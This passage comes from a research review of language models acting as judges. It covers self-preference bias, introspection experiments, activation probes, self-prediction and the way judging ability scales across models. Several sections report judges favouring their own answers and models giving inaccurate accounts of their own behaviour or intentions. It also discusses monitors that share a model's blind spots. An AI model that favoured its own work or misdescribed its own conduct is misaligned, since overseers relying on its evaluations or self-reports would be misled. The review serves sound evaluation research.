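Another way to separate quality from bias is to compare only answers that are about equally good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, collected answers to 100 questions from each of 20 models. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer on a ten-point scale, and the researchers paired answers whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25. They measured how often a judge chose its own answer from such pairs and compared this with a baseline from pairs that didn't include its answers. The baseline is meant to remove the effects of answer order and general tastes in style.

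A model that chooses at random would look fair on this test, so the researchers also gave each judge pairs in which one answer was clearly better, by at least 2.5 points, and required the judge to pick the better one at least 80% of the time.

Żatuchin counted eight of the 20 judges as favouring their own answers and nine as favouring other models' answers. An average over all the judges would hide most of this, because the two groups partly cancel out. A developer who assumes that a given model overrates itself might therefore correct its scores in the wrong direction.

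The weak point is the measure of equal quality. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on the typical answer, more than twice the margin within which two answers counted as equal. In a check on 1,000 responses chosen because they were hard to separate, the pairings agreed with human experts' groupings 79.8% of the time. Some pairs must therefore contain a better answer, and a judge that correctly preferred it would seem biased. The scoring models may also favor certain kinds of answers, and so rate some pairs as equal when people would not.

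### Criteria that a program can check

Precise standards should reduce bias if vague ones leave room for it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this with 12 judges in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Each judge decided whether an answer met separate criteria, such as containing no commas or passing a particular software test, rather than giving an overall score. A program checked whether the answer actually met each criterion. The researchers divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

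On IFEval, a set of simple instructions about format and wording, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were reliably so. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, most judges clearly favoured their own failures. The ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.97 for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss-120B and 20.15 for GPT-5.

GPT-5's ratio of 20 may be less alarming than it sounds. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so it probably passed very few of the other models' failures. If it passed 0.5% of those and 10% of its own, the ratio would be 20. Dividing by the rate for other models corrects for general leniency, but not for differences in how subtle each writer's errors are. GPT-5's programs may fail for reasons that any judge would find hard to see. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for item difficulty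 and judge quality, but the ratio of 20 doesn't include such an adjustment. Jin's statistical model includes one through the term $g_i$.

On IFEval, self-preference was much stronger when judges chose between two answers than when they checked criteria or gave scores. The same models also favoured their own output more when they were better at identifying it. This is only weak evidence that models favour their text because they recognise it, since familiar text would be both easier to identify and more appealing.

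### Medical answers ranked by eight models

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Eight models answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the writers' names hidden and the order shuffled. The instructions told the judges not to try to work out who had written each answer.

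The researchers compared judges on the same answer:

$$\text{rank bias} = \text{average rank from the other seven judges} - \text{rank from the writer}$$

Rank 1 is best, so a positive value means that the writer ranked its answer higher than the others did. Writing well doesn't raise a model's value, since a good answer should receive a good rank from everyone. Leniency can't affect the result either, because a judge that moves one answer up has to move another down.

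All eight judges, including those whose answers ranked among the weakest, favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias remained when the researchers removed the scoring criteria. The judges showed it without being told who wrote each answer, and telling them reduced it slightly, by 0.09 places. In 200 simulated consultations with patients, the bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, and didn't clearly change with the length of the conversation.

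This is good evidence that current models rank their own answers differently from how other models rank them. It doesn't show that a model is wrong about its own answer, because the study compared the judges' rankings with each other and not with a known correct ranking. A model might rank its own answer highly because it prefers its own style, or because it agrees with the treatment the answer recommends. It could also be right about the treatment when the other seven are wrong.

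### Descriptions of the same facts

Żatuchin's own analysis found no clear self-preference. It used data from Laurito and colleagues (2025), who had five models and a person describe the same products, research papers and films. The same five models then acted as buyers or readers, chose between a model's description and the human one, and strongly preferred the model's. Each of the five chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, whereas people chose them 36% of the time.

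Żatuchin tested whether a model preferred its own descriptions beyond this general preference. The method has the same structure as Jin's. It estimates how much judges overall like each writer's text and how much each judge likes model-written text in general, then measures the preference that remains when a model judges its own text. That preference was 1.3 percentage points for products, −1.0 for papers and 5.4 for films, or 1.9 for all three together.

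To test whether chance could explain these figures, Żatuchin reassigned which judge counted as "self" for each writer, in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen of the 120 gave an overall figure at least as large as the real one, so chance could explain the result. The analysis would have detected a true preference of five points 97% of the time, but it can't rule out a preference of three points or less. The order of the descriptions had a large effect on the choices, but removing the cases decided by order did not change the result.

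All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the answer matters to its business. The underlying counts are public, so others can check the calculation.

These results may conflict less than they appear to. The product descriptions were all based on the same facts, so a judge had no wrong conclusion of its own to agree with. A program or a medical answer contains the writer's conclusions, which a judge with the same weights is likely to reach again. Żatuchin makes a similar distinction when discussing an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2024), in which models answering questions favoured background passages they had written themselves. The preference was 14.8 points, but a model's own passage also restates conclusions the model had already reached.

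If shared beliefs are the main cause, self-preference should be strongest where the model is confidently wrong and weakest where checking is easy. The difference between LiveCodeBench and IFEval fits this prediction, and so does Guey and Bougault's failure to find self-preference in edits that a program could check. But nobody has tested the explanation directly, by varying shared beliefs and familiar wording separately in one experiment.

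### Judges with different trained characters

Developers also train models to have a particular character, meaning a set of values and dispositions. This training changes the weights, so two judges built on the same base model may evaluate a text differently. In November 2026, Garg tested this by having models with different trained characters score the same stories (*Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*).

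The same stories got different scores depending on the judge's character. Judges only slightly favoured stories from their own character or model family, and judges from the author's model family were no better at recognising the author's character.

A judge can therefore score its own text highly because of its taste, without favouring itself. If training makes a model value gentle endings, it will probably write more of them and give them higher marks, whoever wrote them. Hiding the author can't remove this effect. Garg was motivated by a version of this problem. The best monitor for a model may be one built on the same base model, but that monitor may also have the same values and blind spots.

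### Whether stronger judges are less biased

A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, so as a judge it has fewer wrong answers of its own to favour. But it may be more likely to favour the mistakes it does make. Roytburg's results for five sizes of Qwen2.5 on MMLU show both trends. The last column is the difference between how often the model votes for its own wrong answer and how often it votes for another model's.

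| Judge | Own wrong answers tested | Votes for own wrong answer | Excess due to self-preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 173 | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 111 | 52.8% | 10.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70 | 60.0% | 12.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 66 | 67.6% | 17.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 50 | 62.0% | 19.3 points |

Multiplying the columns gives the number of undeserved votes. The smallest model would vote for its own wrong answer about 93 times, and self-preference would account for about 5 of those votes. The largest would do so 31 times, but self-preference would account for about 10. The larger model is therefore the better judge overall, despite being more biased.

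The errors a larger model still makes are also harder to spot, and the table can't fully separate this from bias. The trend doesn't hold on a set of 500 maths problems, where Llama models with 3 billion to 70 billion weights all voted for their own wrong answers slightly less often than for other models' wrong answers.

Yang and colleagues found no sign that capability makes judges fairer. Across their 20 models, greater capability was often unrelated to self-preference or went with more of it. They call models that judge quality well but still favour themselves "Machiavellian judges", although nothing in the experiment shows intent. GPT-5 fits the description on LiveCodeBench, where it had the highest accuracy and the highest ratio. The Gemma models in the same test were much less accurate, and the two larger ones had ratios close to 1.

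More reasoning hasn't reliably reduced self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found that greater reasoning effort didn't reduce it on IFEval. Roytburg and colleagues had judges reason step by step before voting, which reduced the bias in some cases but often increased it in Qwen models. Changes to the judging procedure worked better. Yang and colleagues cut self-preference by 31.5% on average by having judges compare answers on one quality at a time. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of judges from five model families was at least as accurate as the individual judges and less biased, though some self-preference remained.

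## Measurements inside the model

The experiments so far relied on what models wrote. Researchers who have a model's weights can also read its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text, to find out what information is present at some point in the computation. They can change the activations to test whether the model's verdict depends on that information.

### Words put into a model's mouth

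Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used this method at Anthropic to test whether models consult their earlier activations when asked about their own output. Lindsey gave a model a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and asked which word it thought of, but filled in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

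A model could reach this answer by working out from the transcript what it would have said, or by comparing "bread" with the prediction it had already computed just before that word. To find out which it does, Lindsey changed the earlier activations but not the text.

This required a numerical pattern representing bread. To get it, Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words. Lindsey added this pattern to the activations on the clock sentence, which had roughly the effect of making bread the topic, although the sentence didn't mention it. Lindsey then asked the same question about the planted reply.

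With the matching pattern added, the model became more likely to accept the planted word as intended, and it tended to invent a reason why the word had come to mind. Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random pairs of sentence and word, and used two controls. A pattern for a different word did not have the same effect, so the disturbance alone wasn't the cause. Adding the right pattern after the planted reply didn't have that effect either, so the model's answer depended partly on activations from before the reply.

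Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, all now several releases old. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many of the others showed a smaller one.

This access proved unreliable in a related test by Lindsey, who told models that a "thought" might have been injected into their activations and asked whether they detected one. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in only about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have relied on its own words. None of the standard models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. When asked the vaguer question of whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 gave only 2 answers out of 50 that suggested real detection.

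The planted-word test also worked by getting the model to claim, wrongly, that it had chosen a word. This error is good evidence that the model uses an internal signal, but it shows that the signal can mislead the model.

### Why a fresh call lacks this signal

The signal is a comparison between a word and what the model predicted at that point in the conversation. The prediction depends on all the text before the word, and that text is still in the context in a later turn. In a fresh call, different text comes before "bread", so the model never computes what it would have replied to the original request and has nothing to compare "bread" with.

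A developer could restore the signal by sending the whole conversation in its original form, but the call would then be another turn in that conversation instead of a fresh call. A newer model given the same transcript would compute its own predictions, which would show only whether that model expected the word.

The signal is also of limited use for finding mistakes. It measures whether the text matches what the model would have written, and a model's own mistakes usually do match. When GPT-4 rhymed "sky" with "sigh", it had probably predicted "sigh". The signal is better at detecting words that someone else inserted.

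A model's judgement of whether it wrote a text draws partly on clues in the text. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) planted answers that went against Claude Opus 4.5's usual preferences. When asked, the model denied writing 9% to 35% of them, depending on how they were planted, and never denied writing its own answers. An unfamiliar style made models more likely to deny writing a text. On programming tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim successful attempts as their own than failed ones, which suggests that they partly inferred authorship from quality.

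### Signals that the written verdict leaves out

A model's activations may contain information about an answer's quality that doesn't appear in its written verdict. Li, Zhang and colleagues looked for such information in four small models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). A different model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answered questions from GSM8K, the harder maths set MATH, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek-V3 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 for qualities such as logic, factual accuracy and fluency.

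The small models read the same answers and grading instructions. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict DeepSeek's scores from the small models' activations, usually with fewer than 100 examples of each score. When the probes only had to separate high scores from low ones, their F1 was about 80% to 90%. On the full five-point scale, it was 50% to 60%, compared with about 20% for guessing. The small models' written scores were much worse. For logic on MATH, Qwen3-0.6B reached 18% and Qwen3-1.7B reached 15%.

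The comparison favours the probes, because they learned from graded examples and the prompted models saw none. However, the probes also beat a small model fine-tuned on the same data. A more serious limitation is that the labels came from DeepSeek, so a probe that copied DeepSeek's mistakes would score well. The answers also came from a different model, so the study covers what a model computes while reading another model's text, not while writing its own.

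Miao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Circe*, had five open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters answer questions from six benchmarks. They computed a score for each answer from the activations and token probabilities of the model that wrote it. They used the benchmarks' answer keys to determine which answers were right.

Their main new measure concerns two parts of each layer. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes the result. Miao and colleagues ran the feed-forward network with and without the information from attention and took the difference:

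$$\Delta m_{\ell} = F_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1} + a_{\ell}) - F_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the input to layer $\ell$, $a_{\ell}$ is what attention adds to it, and $F_{\ell}$ is the feed-forward network. The measure is the average similarity in direction between $a_{\ell}$ in one layer and $\Delta m$ in the next four layers. It tended to be higher for correct answers. Miao and colleagues suggest that a higher value reflects more coherent processing, but the only evidence for this is the correlation.

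Circe combines this measure with measures of how the activations move from layer to layer and how much probability the model assigned to its own words. The table gives the average AUROC, the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one. The second column is for P(True), the probability the model gives when asked whether its answer is true, as in Kadavath's experiments.

| Questions | P(True) | Perplexity | Best rival method | Circe |
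| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Reasoning | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Knowledge | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

When asked to judge their own answers, these models did slightly worse on average than a coin toss. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.30 in mathematics, which means it was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Its verdicts still contained information about correctness, since reversing them would give 0.70. Llama 3 8B scored 0.44 in mathematics but 0.79 on a mixture of GSM8K and the harder TheoremQA. Circe scored 0.83 on the same mixture. A judge can do well on such a mixture just by giving less confidence to answers from the harder set.

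Circe is also an unreliable filter. At a cut-off that accepts 95% of right maths answers, it also accepts 64% of wrong ones. The new measure raises the overall AUROC only from 0.70 to 0.72.

Circe needs no training, but the researchers used labelled answers to decide how much weight to give each measure. The best weight for the new measure was 76% on knowledge questions and 7% on reasoning, so no single internal signal tracked correctness on every type of question. Trained probes had more trouble with new material. Two earlier probes, trained on other data, scored between 0.46 and 0.58 on four benchmarks. Li's probes might also lose much of their accuracy outside the benchmarks they were trained on.

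### What 160 examples can bring out

A probe reads a model's activations from outside. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write the scores itself. They started with Qwen3-4B-Base, which had been trained only to continue text. After seeing a few worked examples, the model answered an open-ended request and predicted how GPT-5.4 would score the answer, from 0 to 9, on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers measured agreement as

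$$\left(1 - \frac{\text{MAE}}{9}\right)^2$$

where MAE is the average gap between the predicted and actual scores. They call this calibration, but it measures agreement with another judge and not whether confidence matches accuracy.

Before training, agreement on the main test was 0.63, or a gap of roughly 1.8 points. The researchers trained the model for 15 rounds on the same 160 requests. Each round first rewarded the model for good answers and accurate predictions, then trained it on GPT-5.4's actual scores. This second step corrected only the score tokens, so it didn't directly train the answers. Agreement rose to 0.73, or a gap of about 1.3 points. A similar method without the second step reached 0.68 with about 5,000 requests.

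Part of the improvement could have come from better answers. If a model overrates its work and the work improves, its scores become more accurate even if its judgement doesn't improve. This may have happened on the main test, where the answers improved noticeably. Better answers explain little of the gain on WildBench, another set of open-ended requests, where quality barely changed (0.560 to 0.567) and agreement rose from 0.50 to 0.61. Agreement also rose with two judges that were not used in training, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The researchers trained each version only once, so they don't know how much the results vary between runs.

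Zhang, Shan and colleagues conclude that the model already had the ability and training only brought it out. The small training set supports this conclusion, since 160 requests seem too few to teach a model what makes an answer helpful or correct. Before training, the model's five most likely digits included GPT-5.4's score 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because judges use some scores much more than others, and a model that always favoured the five most common scores would also beat 50% without reading the answer.

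The training could also have taught the model something simple and new, such as how strictly GPT-5.4 scores. Training on the same answers with the scores shuffled would be one way to check. The model would then learn GPT-5.4's usual range of scores but not which answers deserve high ones, so any further gain from training on the real scores would have to come from judging the answers.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as an ability. A model's activations can contain information about quality even if the model can't reliably turn it into a score. A small change in the weights could let it do so. The most likely explanation of the 160-example result seems to be that the model learned to report information its activations already contained.

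Work on injected concepts shows a similar pattern. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which light fine-tuning taught models to detect up to 95.5% of injections, with no false alarms, and to name 71.2% of concepts that had not appeared in training. Lindsey's best models, which were different models, detected about 20% without such training. A little training could therefore improve a new release's self-evaluation even if its writing stayed much the same.

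### Predicting its own behaviour

A model with good access to its own workings should be able to predict what it will do. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested 18 models on nine kinds of prediction, such as how likely the model was to answer a question correctly or whether a change to the prompt would change its answer. The researchers compared each prediction with what the same model did in separate runs.

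In one example, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, so together they weigh 623 pounds. The researchers added a false note giving Alex's recorded weight as 497 pounds instead of 498. GPT-5.5 changed its answer to 622 in 9 of 10 runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all 10. In a separate query, the researchers showed each model both versions of the problem and asked whether its answers would differ. Both models said no, explaining that they would rely on the arithmetic.

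Simple accuracy would flatter a model that rarely changes its answer and always predicts no change, just as it flatters a judge that accepts everything. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtracted the score of a simple rule that uses only the model's overall tendencies:

$$\text{skill} = \text{score of the model's predictions} - \text{score of the simple rule}$$

A skill of 0 means the model does no better than the rule. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged only 0.147. The scale slightly understates performance, because when the rule already scores 0.6, a model can gain at most 0.4. Still, some errors were large. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code for one task would use certain built-in functions, but only one of its five programs did.

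Reinforcement learning on examples of the models' own behaviour improved three open models' average skill at predicting that behaviour. But the improvement didn't consistently depend on access to their own workings. After training, a Qwen model could predict a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model could. If the Llama model had useful private information about itself, it should have made the better predictions. When Qwen3-8B was paired with GPT-oss-20B, however, models had an advantage in predicting themselves on one task.

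These tests are harder in one respect than judging a finished answer, because the model has to predict text it can't see. A model can therefore be poor at predicting its own text and still be good at evaluating it. However, poor self-prediction suggests that a model that judges its work well is probably reading the work carefully rather than drawing on special knowledge of itself.

### Which judgements need internal state

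Whether a poem rhymes, a multiplication is correct or a patch fixes a bug depends only on the text and the task. A fresh call to the same model or a different model can therefore judge it, computing its own activations as it reads. Li's probes used such activations, from a model reading answers that another model had written.

Whether a model would have written a given word, and how uncertain it was while writing, depend on its weights and the original conversation. A fresh call has the weights but not the conversation, and a newer release has different weights. A developer who runs the model can save the token probabilities and activations, or recompute them later from the original prompt and answer. Circe's results suggest this is worth doing for some tasks, since these measurements can separate right answers from wrong ones better than the model's own verdict does.

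Anyone who can run a model can test how it responds to a different prompt, without relying on the model's introspection or a judge. Ten runs were enough to show that GPT-5.5 usually adopted the false weight, contrary to its own prediction.

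## Comparisons across model sizes and releases where the right answer is known

To find out whether stronger models judge better, researchers give many models the same judging test, using questions with known answers. The results depend on whose text the models judge, because when each model judges its own answers, the models are judging different text.

### What a model gains by filtering its own answers

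Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, made an early comparison of this kind (this is not the Song who tested fresh sessions). They had models from seven open families write 128 answers to each question in GSM8K and in the harder maths set MATH. Each model then judged its own answers, and the researchers kept those it rated highly. They call the resulting change in accuracy the generation-verification gap:

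$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f[g]) - J(f)$$

Here $f$ is the writer, $g$ is the judge, $J(f)$ is the share of the writer's answers that are right, and $f[g]$ stands for the answers left after the judge filters them. In self-evaluation, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

The relative gap divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement and then averages over all questions:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{rel}}(f,g) = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \frac{J_x(f[g]) - J_x(f)}{1 - J_x(f)}$$

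where $J_x$ is the share of right answers to question $x$. Suppose filtering raises that share from 50% to 75% on one question and from 90% to 95% on another. The absolute gains are 25 points and 5 points, but the relative gain is 50% both times, because filtering has halved the error rate.

Only the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used to train the model. In one set of results for four Qwen-2 models, filtering gained 0.6, 2.8, 2.0 and 2.1 points, from the smallest model to the largest. The larger models had fewer errors left to remove, so a similar gain was a larger share of those errors, as in the earlier worked example. Song and colleagues conjecture that the relative gap rises by about the same amount each time training computation doubles.

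The growth was steady when a model wrote out its reasoning and then gave a score from 1 to 10, but not when the researchers used only the probability that the model's next word would be "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". With some versions of that second method, even mid-sized models such as Llama 3 8B and Qwen-1.5 32B gained nothing.

Some of the growth that Song and colleagues found in the relative gap could come from better writing rather than better judgement, because even an unchanged judge removes a larger share of a better writer's errors.

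Their second experiment is better evidence. They paired Llama-2 and Qwen-2 models of different sizes, so that one wrote and another judged. A larger judge produced a larger gap when the writer was fixed, and a larger writer produced a smaller gap when the judge was fixed. Because the first comparison keeps the text the same, it shows that the larger models in these two families were better judges.

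Song and colleagues also tested models on four-by-four sudoku puzzles, where a judge can check an answer in a few steps by looking for repeated digits and comparing the solution with the starting grid. Filtering raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen-2 model from 8.8% to 25.8%, but the smaller Qwen-2 models still gained almost nothing. The researchers suggest that this is because models see plenty of marked maths in training but little marked sudoku. Their explanation is close to the retrieval objection that Stechly and colleagues raised.

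### Facts that a model can recognise but not recall

On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, filtering barely helped models of any size. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41.5% correctly and gained at most 0.3 points. Song and colleagues explain that a model has either learned a fact or not, so judging its own answers adds little.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. During training, they asked each model to name the cure, and separately asked whether a proposed cure was right. All the models learned to check the facts before they could produce them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models quickly lost the ability to produce the old ones, but lost the ability to check them more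 slowly. The larger models kept more of their ability to check.

Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answer, while Song and colleagues had models judge their own attempts. A model may recognise a name that it can't retrieve. If it can't retrieve the name, all 128 attempts may be wrong, and then the filter has no correct answer to keep. A model can therefore be good at checking facts and still gain nothing from self-evaluation.

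Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in commercial models, using real facts. GPT-5.4 gave the right score for about half of the professional basketball games it was asked about from around 2013. When the researchers proposed a score, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. It did well at both tasks for share prices in most years, which are much more widely published, and poorly at both for old lottery numbers. The gap between checking and answering was largest for facts the model had probably seen a few times.

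A large gap therefore doesn't mean that a model is a good judge. The smaller versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 were worse at checking answers than the full versions, but their gaps were larger because they fell even further behind at answering. More reasoning didn't close the gap, and it made the GPT models more willing to accept proposed answers, whether right or wrong.

A new release could also give current answers but still accept outdated ones when judging. When Davidson and colleagues trained models further on a changed answer to an invented fact, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the new and old answers. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a weaker form of this with the American pop charts. They were less likely to reject a song that had held the same position in a neighbouring week than another song from the top ten.

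### Better judges and harder errors

A new release may be a better judge than the old one but catch a smaller share of its own mistakes, because its mistakes are harder to spot. The invented figures below illustrate this.

| Share of wrong answers rejected | Old model's answers | New model's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model as judge | 50% | 20% |
| New model as judge | 70% | 40% |

When both models judge the same set of answers, the new one always catches 20 percentage points more of the mistakes. But the old model catches 50% of its own mistakes, while the new model catches only 40% of its own. A developer who measured only self-evaluation would therefore conclude that the new model was a worse judge.

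How well a model catches errors can depend heavily on which model wrote the text. In *Variation in Verification*, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions written by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. When strong models wrote the solutions, GPT-4o was hardly more useful for filtering out wrong ones than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, because both missed most of the errors.

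Judges accepted fewer right answers on harder problems, but the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend. They often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, which leads to wrong judgments when their own solution is wrong. On the harder problems, the judge had made a mistake of its own in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a right answer.

Models that were better at solving problems were also better at judging answers to problems of medium difficulty, with a correlation above 0.9. But on hard maths problems, the average of the judges' true-positive and true-negative rates levelled off at about 65%, no matter how good the judge was at maths. Stronger judges therefore improved results least on the problems that the models writing the answers found hardest. These problems were hard for models from 2024 and early 2025, so newer models would presumably reach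 this limit on harder problems.

### Leading models judging competition proofs

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on harder material. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to 80 recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in these solutions. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake or relied on an earlier one. Twenty-nine models then judged the same steps.

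The study reports two different averages of TPR and TNR for each judge, from which both rates can be calculated. The table gives these rates for six of the judges.

| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% |
| o3 | 95% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 10% |

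Nearly all the difference is in the last column. The weakest judges accepted almost everything, and judges that were better at difficult maths generally caught more errors. Longer reasoning also helped, raising the open model gpt-oss-120B from 61 to 75 on one of the two averages. Taking majority votes over many short attempts did not meaningfully improve the smaller gpt-oss-20B.

The grading rule makes the judges look somewhat better than they are, because one early mistake can make ten later steps wrong, and a judge that catches it can get credit for all eleven. GPT-5 averaged 71% across flawed and flawless solutions when it had to name the first wrong step or state that there was none.

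Pandit and colleagues also tested how the three models that wrote the solutions judged their own work. Gemini accepted 93% of its own correct steps but only 85% of GPT-5's, and it caught fewer errors in its own solutions than in the others'. This looks like the self-preference other researchers have found in strong judges, but GPT-5 also caught fewer errors in Gemini's solutions than in its own or Claude's, so at least part of the reason must be that Gemini's errors were convincing. Claude's errors were the easiest for all three models to catch.

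The researchers conclude that judging was easier than solving, because the share of steps that a model judged correctly was usually higher than the share it had written correctly. This is weak evidence, because a model that got every step wrong and rejected everything it was shown would score 0% for solving and 100% for judging. The comparison does show that the models usually judged better than a judge that accepted every step, since that judge's score would equal the model's score for solving.

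### Writing proofs and judging them

A direct way to test whether models that write better answers also judge answers better is to have the same models do both on the same problems. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 31 problems at doctoral qualifying exam level. Eleven models wrote proofs and judged 91 proofs that experts had marked. A rejection counted as correct only if the model's reasons agreed with the experts'. The table shows six of the models.

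| Model | Own proofs that were correct | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 62% | 53% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51% | 96% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 68% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 99% | 41% |
| GLM-5.2 | 36% | 82% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6% | 96% | 32% |

Kong and colleagues ranked the models on each skill and compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Skill at writing proofs had a correlation of 0.784 with skill at rejecting invalid proofs and −0.492 with skill at accepting valid ones. Models that wrote better proofs tended to reject more proofs, both invalid and valid, so writing skill only weakly predicted a score that combined the two judging skills (0.214).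 GLM-5.2 had the best combined score but ranked in the middle at writing proofs.

The better writers may have been better at telling good proofs from bad, or just stricter. The measure $d'$ from the leniency experiments can help separate these explanations. On a larger set of 888 proofs, with reasons ignored, GPT-5.5 accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones, while gpt-oss-120b accepted 95.2% and rejected 38.7%. Both models therefore have a $d'$ of about 1.4. By this rough measure, GPT-5.5, the best writer, and gpt-oss-120b, the worst, were equally good at telling valid proofs from invalid ones, and GPT-5.5 was just much stricter. Kong and colleagues examined 95 valid proofs that GPT-5.5 had rejected and found that it had been too strict about 94 of them, for example by treating a conventional omission as a serious error.

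The same calculation gives very different results for Hard2Verify, about 2.4 for GPT-5 and 0.9 for Llama 3.3 70B, so the stronger model was better there at telling right from wrong. One likely reason is that Kong and colleagues kept only proofs on which one model's repeated verdicts had disagreed, which removed the easy cases. Their models were also closer in ability, since even gpt-oss-120b was one of the better judges on Hard2Verify.

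The correlation of 0.214 is also imprecise, because with only eleven models, two of which are GPT-5.5 at different settings, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. The study's evidence that writing skill is unrelated to overall judging ability is weaker than its evidence that better writers reject more proofs.

### When an upgrade makes no clear difference

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested whether larger or newer models judge better. It compared each model with the next in two series, four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases, on three sets of paired answers. Only two of the 18 comparisons showed a reliable gain in accuracy, both for the step from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B. No MiniMax upgrade changed accuracy by more than 2.2 points.

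Only LLMBar comes close to having answers that can be checked, because the other two sets used people's preferences as the standard. Its accuracy results rose from 46.3% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 61.7% for the next one and 67.8% for the largest. This is a clear improvement across the whole series, although most steps from one model size to the next showed no clear improvement.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) found a much closer link between ability and judgement. The study tested decision models, such as TypeSafe's Jev, which choose an option and give its probability without writing any text. Across 12 of these models, judging accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with scores on a general leaderboard that contains no judging tasks. The correlation was 0.89 without one family whose leaderboard scores came from later versions. With a second leaderboard, the correlation was 0.95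 for nine models and 0.78 without that family.

The two findings are compatible because the correlation covers a wide range of ability, while an upgrade usually changes ability only slightly. Suppose 12 judges have true accuracies of 64%, 66% and so on up to 86%, and their leaderboard scores rise in step. This is close to the range of Subramanian's models, which ran from about 65% to 86%. If each judge evaluates 419 pairs, the size of LLMBar, chance will typically shift each measured accuracy by about two points. The correlation with the leaderboard will still be about 0.96, but two neighbouring judges will be ranked in the wrong order about a quarter of the time, and a test will rarely find a reliable difference between them. A leaderboard is therefore useful for making a shortlist, but it can't replace testing two close candidates on the developer's own material.

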